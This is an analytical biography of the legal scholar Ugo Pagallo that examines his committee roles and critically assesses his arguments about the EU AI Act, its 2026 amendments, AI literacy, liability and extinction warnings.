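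Pagallo sat on the personal data committee of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international association of engineers. The initiative issued the second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017, with contributions from 250 people. A year later, AI4People condensed it and five other statements, and Pagallo took part in that work too. Nexa describes his IEEE work as finished.

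Pagallo was still working with the World Health Organization in 2024, when the Cambridge handbook listed him as part of its AI for Health project. The biographies name no publication from this work. His own writing on health includes a 2019 article, written with several co-authors, on standards for autonomous surgical robots, and the book *Il dovere alla salute* ("the duty to health", 2022). He has also collaborated with the Japanese government, according to the handbook and the online forum Syndicate, but neither gives a date or a task, or links the collaboration to his interest in the Tokku zones.

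Many of these biographies repeat old text. Georgetown Law and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, both call Pagallo a current member of the liability expert group and credit him with eleven monographs. Nexa's page has been updated to list thirteen monographs, but it also calls him a current member. His formation within the group held its last recorded meeting in May 2019 and reported that November, so it is safer to treat this role as past.

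Pagallo became vice-president of the Italian Association of Legal Informatics in 2013 and still held the post in 2024, according to the Cambridge handbook. He was a fellow at the Nexa Center for Internet and Society, part of the Politecnico di Torino, and is now a trustee there. He also sits on the scientific board of Turin's planetarium.

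## Criticism of the AI Act and views on AI risk

In *The middle-out approach*, Pagallo, Casanovas and Madelin (2019) study ways of governing technology that fall between government regulation and self-regulation by companies. They borrow the name from computer science, where a designer can start from the finished product (top-down), its smallest parts (bottom-up) or somewhere in the middle. Top-down and bottom-up governance correspond to Hayek's *taxis* and *cosmos*, which Pagallo had been using since 2010.

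Their main example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2016. Legislators set out principles, for instance that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. Each organisation then decides how to comply and must be able to prove that it does, an arrangement lawyers call co-regulation. A hospital may encrypt its records or replace patients' names with codes, but it has to show that its method is adequate.

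The three doubt that the EU could just copy this model for AI. In 2019 there was no agreed list of principles for every field of AI, many of the problems had nothing to do with personal data, and cars, drones and financial services already had their own rules. They describe two alternatives. Under "monitored self-regulation", companies would set their own standards, and the Commission would consider further action only if their services seemed unlikely to meet its experts' ethics guidelines. The second relies on coordination, for example through a European AI observatory, a regulator that helps other regulators, and test zones like Japan's. AI4People (2019) also calls such coordination mechanisms "middle-out".

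Pagallo and colleagues explicitly decline to judge whether any of these models works. Nearly every modern law on technology combines orders with some discretion, so the approach is more useful for classifying laws than for choosing between them.

### A ladder with extra switches

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, relies on technical standards for others and encourages voluntary codes for the rest. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, analyses its design with a scheme of three approaches that Floridi and three co-authors published in 2023. With a "switch", lawmakers regulate anything that counts as AI. With a "ladder", they sort uses of AI by risk. With a "matrix", they consider several features at once, such as the data, the type of model and the social setting.

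For example, a switch would cover a program that ranks job applicants because the program uses machine learning, and a ladder would cover it because recruitment can seriously affect people's lives. With a matrix, regulators would also ask what data the program learnt from and how it reaches its rankings.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI according to their risk. It would ban unacceptable uses, require certification for high-risk ones, impose transparency duties on some others, such as chatbots, and leave low-risk uses largely alone. This approach suited the principle of technological neutrality, because a law about uses can ignore how engineers build the system. Pagallo values neutrality because it helps legislators avoid blocking useful innovation and having to amend the law whenever technology changes.

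ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while the AI Act was still being negotiated. Its language model could write essays, code or medical advice, so it did not fit clearly into the proposal's risk levels, which were based on use. Parliament responded in June 2023 with amendments that used the term "foundation model" 62 times. The final Act calls these models "general-purpose" and adds definitions of general-purpose systems, "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk". Pagallo regards each definition as another test of which rules apply, added on top of the risk levels, and calls the result "a legal monster".

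The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers commonly estimate this total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters falls just below the threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 9 × 10^24 operations) and above it if trained on 20 trillion (1.2 × 10^25). Pagallo writes that the presumption covers all large language models, but this is wrong because many fall far below the threshold.

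He also writes that technological neutrality "vanished" from the Act. The Commission promised in 2021 to define AI as neutrally as possible, and he finds no reference to the principle in the later versions. But the definition itself became more neutral. The 2021 draft covered software developed with techniques listed in an annex, while the final Article 3 covers a "machine-based system" with some degree of autonomy, regardless of technique. His criticism is fair only for the chapter on general-purpose models, where a company's duties depend on the kind of model and the amount of computing.

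There is a good case for that chapter. A firm that builds a tutoring app on another company's model usually cannot inspect the training data, and a flaw in the model can affect every app that relies on it. The model's developer is much better placed to test it. Pagallo concedes that many of Parliament's measures "made sense", but he doesn't explain how a law that regulated only uses could have achieved the same thing. The threshold is crude, because an efficiently trained small model can outperform an older and larger one, but developers can calculate before release whether a model meets it, and Article 51 allows the Commission to adjust it as hardware and algorithms improve.

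### Four complaints and the example of the environment

Pagallo argues that the Act as a whole protects some fundamental rights poorly, relies on voluntary measures for lower-risk uses that can still do serious harm, is hard to reconcile with other EU laws, and has an unclear scope because definitions of AI keep multiplying.

Environmental harm illustrates the first two. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union to build a high level of environmental protection into its policies. Pagallo, Ciani Sciolla and Durante (2022), in *The environmental challenges of AI in EU law*, point out that the Commission's draft called this right merely "relevant". The draft's binding requirements dealt with environmental damage only where it also threatened people's health, safety or rights. Pagallo and his co-authors blame a "human-centric" approach and prefer an "onto-centric" one, which protects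 nature for its own sake.

Going to court would probably not fill the gap. *The Environmental Challenges of AI in EU Law* discusses a case about an EU regulation on the ozone layer, in which the Court of Justice would intervene only if legislators had made a "manifest error". The paper therefore recommends environmental impact assessments for AI, wider duties on companies to disclose their environmental impact, and clearer targets based on the disclosed data. It also recommends tackling the underuse of AI in environmental protection, for instance in monitoring pollution or managing energy.

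The paper cites an estimate that information and communication technology could take up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030. In a December 2023 interview with Cantarini, *Entrevista com Ugo Pagallo*, Pagallo spoke of around 30% of energy consumption within a decade. Neither figure is for AI alone, so they are little help in estimating how much damage AI itself will do.

He also told Cantarini that he had signed a letter calling for an assessment of AI's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the final Act requires one, but only for some high-risk uses. For other systems, Article 95 leaves environmental measures to voluntary codes of conduct. *On Twelve Shades of Green* examines twelve legal regimes in the Act that bear on the environment, so the final law does address the environment, but piecemeal. One binding duty, in the chapter Pagallo likes least, requires developers of most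 general-purpose models to document how much energy the models consume.

His complaint about legal certainty is easier to defend. The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays may have to assess its risks under the AI Act, the GDPR and the law on medical devices, each with different criteria. Pagallo calls some provisions that link the Act to other laws "hardly readable", though he doesn't think coordination is impossible.

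### The forecast of constant revision

Pagallo's main prediction is that legislators will have to revise the Act too often as technology changes. He relies on two precedents. In 2000 the EU adopted a directive on electronic money. He argues that new services such as PayPal soon made it obsolete, and legislators replaced it in 2009. In 2008 EU legislators left much of the regulation of drones to national aviation authorities, whose rules diverged, and in 2018 they adopted common rules.

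The precedents support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Both laws lasted nine or ten years, so revision was not too frequent. The e-money directive described its own framework as technology-neutral, so neutrality did not prevent its revision. The drone rules failed mainly because too many authorities were in charge, which has little to do with how legislators define a technology.

The AI Act was amended less than two years after it entered into force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, describes the new law as the Act's first substantive amendment. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the Act was due to apply. Pagallo had written that revision seemed "necessary, or inevitable", but he had expected the process to begin later, with a review due by August 2027.

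But the main reasons for it were problems with implementation rather than technology, according to the recitals (the statements of reasons at the start of an EU law) in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Technical standards were late, member states were slow to set up their authorities, and companies faced a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Legislators therefore postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. They also extended some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

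One change does respond to new technology. Legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, citing the spread of "nudification" apps. The ban also covers providers whose systems foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Legislators added these two uses to the Act's prohibited tier and did not need a new category of model.

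By contrast, the duties on general-purpose models, which Pagallo criticised most sharply, were not delayed and stayed in force, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. With some exceptions, the Omnibus also makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model.

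Several of the other changes support his complaint about legal certainty. The European Parliament and Council moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the law on machines, to avoid overlaps. They also allowed the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. They introduced codes that combine the type of product with the underlying technology, which is a small step towards a matrix, but the codes only determine which certification bodies are competent to assess which AI systems.

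Changing technology may partly explain why the standards were late, which would support Pagallo's forecast, but it is not among the reasons given in the recitals. His forecast is also hard to disprove, because the Act requires regular reviews and he counts the resulting amendments as evidence. A fairer test would be whether legislators have to rewrite the definitions of AI and general-purpose models, which was not the purpose of the 2026 amendment.

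The Omnibus also expands opportunities to test AI systems, which Pagallo had long wanted. It allows the AI Office to set up an EU-wide "sandbox", where companies develop and test systems under supervision, and extends real-world testing to AI in regulated products.

### AI literacy and liability

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that Pagallo had recently written about. Article 4 of the original Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. *The Legal Challenges of AI Literacy Between Enforcement and Compliance*, by Ludovica Paseri, Durante and Pagallo, compares this duty with American policy, where President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. According to the paper's authorship note, all three wrote the introduction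 and conclusion, but Paseri wrote every section in between, so the detailed argument is hers.

She identifies four open problems. Nobody has settled what standard of literacy the law requires. It is unclear who answers for harm caused by ignorance, or whether individuals could claim a right to AI literacy. Lawyers tend to treat compliance as a yes-or-no question, which is a poor way to judge voluntary programmes whose success may be a matter of degree. Standards also take a long time to write, and the technology changes in the meantime.

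Paseri fears a vicious circle in which unequal access to AI and unequal skill in using it make the law less effective, which in turn widens the inequality. This is plausible, but the paper offers no data showing that it is happening. She also observes that lawmakers can hardly abolish ignorance of AI "by decree", and legislators came to a similar view in 2026. Companies now have to take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a particular level of it.

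EU law on liability has changed too. In *LLMs meet the AI Act*, finished in 2024, Pagallo expected two further laws to complement the Act. One was the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on each member state's law.

The other, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law in October 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it is defective. This addresses much of Pagallo's objection about learnt behaviour, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a bad deal made by a trading program.

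### Extinction warnings and the risks he takes seriously

In the subtitle of *LLMs meet the AI Act*, Pagallo asks who the sorcerer's apprentice is. In Goethe's poem, the apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and then cannot stop it. Pagallo's first candidates for the role are the AI companies. In May 2023, business leaders and experts, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pagallo accepts that some of the risks people warn about are real, but finds the source of the warning "at times unconvincing". His example is Altman, who warns of extinction while his company carries on as usual.

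This is a reason to distrust Altman's motives, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. A chief executive might sincerely believe the warning and continue anyway, reasoning that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead. The criticism also does not apply to everyone who signed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google that same month to speak freely about the dangers.

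Pagallo's second candidates are legislators, who may make matters worse with laws they cannot keep up to date. He takes his list of the risks of language models themselves from other researchers. It covers discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, excessive trust in the technology and environmental damage. He does not discuss how an AI system might escape human control, or say which of the extinction warnings he accepts.

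In the interview with Cantarini, he answered a question about the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI by distinguishing misuse from underuse. He said scholars concentrate on misuse because it attracts attention, and neglect the cost of leaving useful systems unused. He put that cost for Italy alone at 2 or 3% of GDP a year, without explaining the calculation. He singled out crime and autonomous weapons among the misuses, and said six years of United Nations talks on such weapons had produced no solid results. The AI Act does not regulate these weapons either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.
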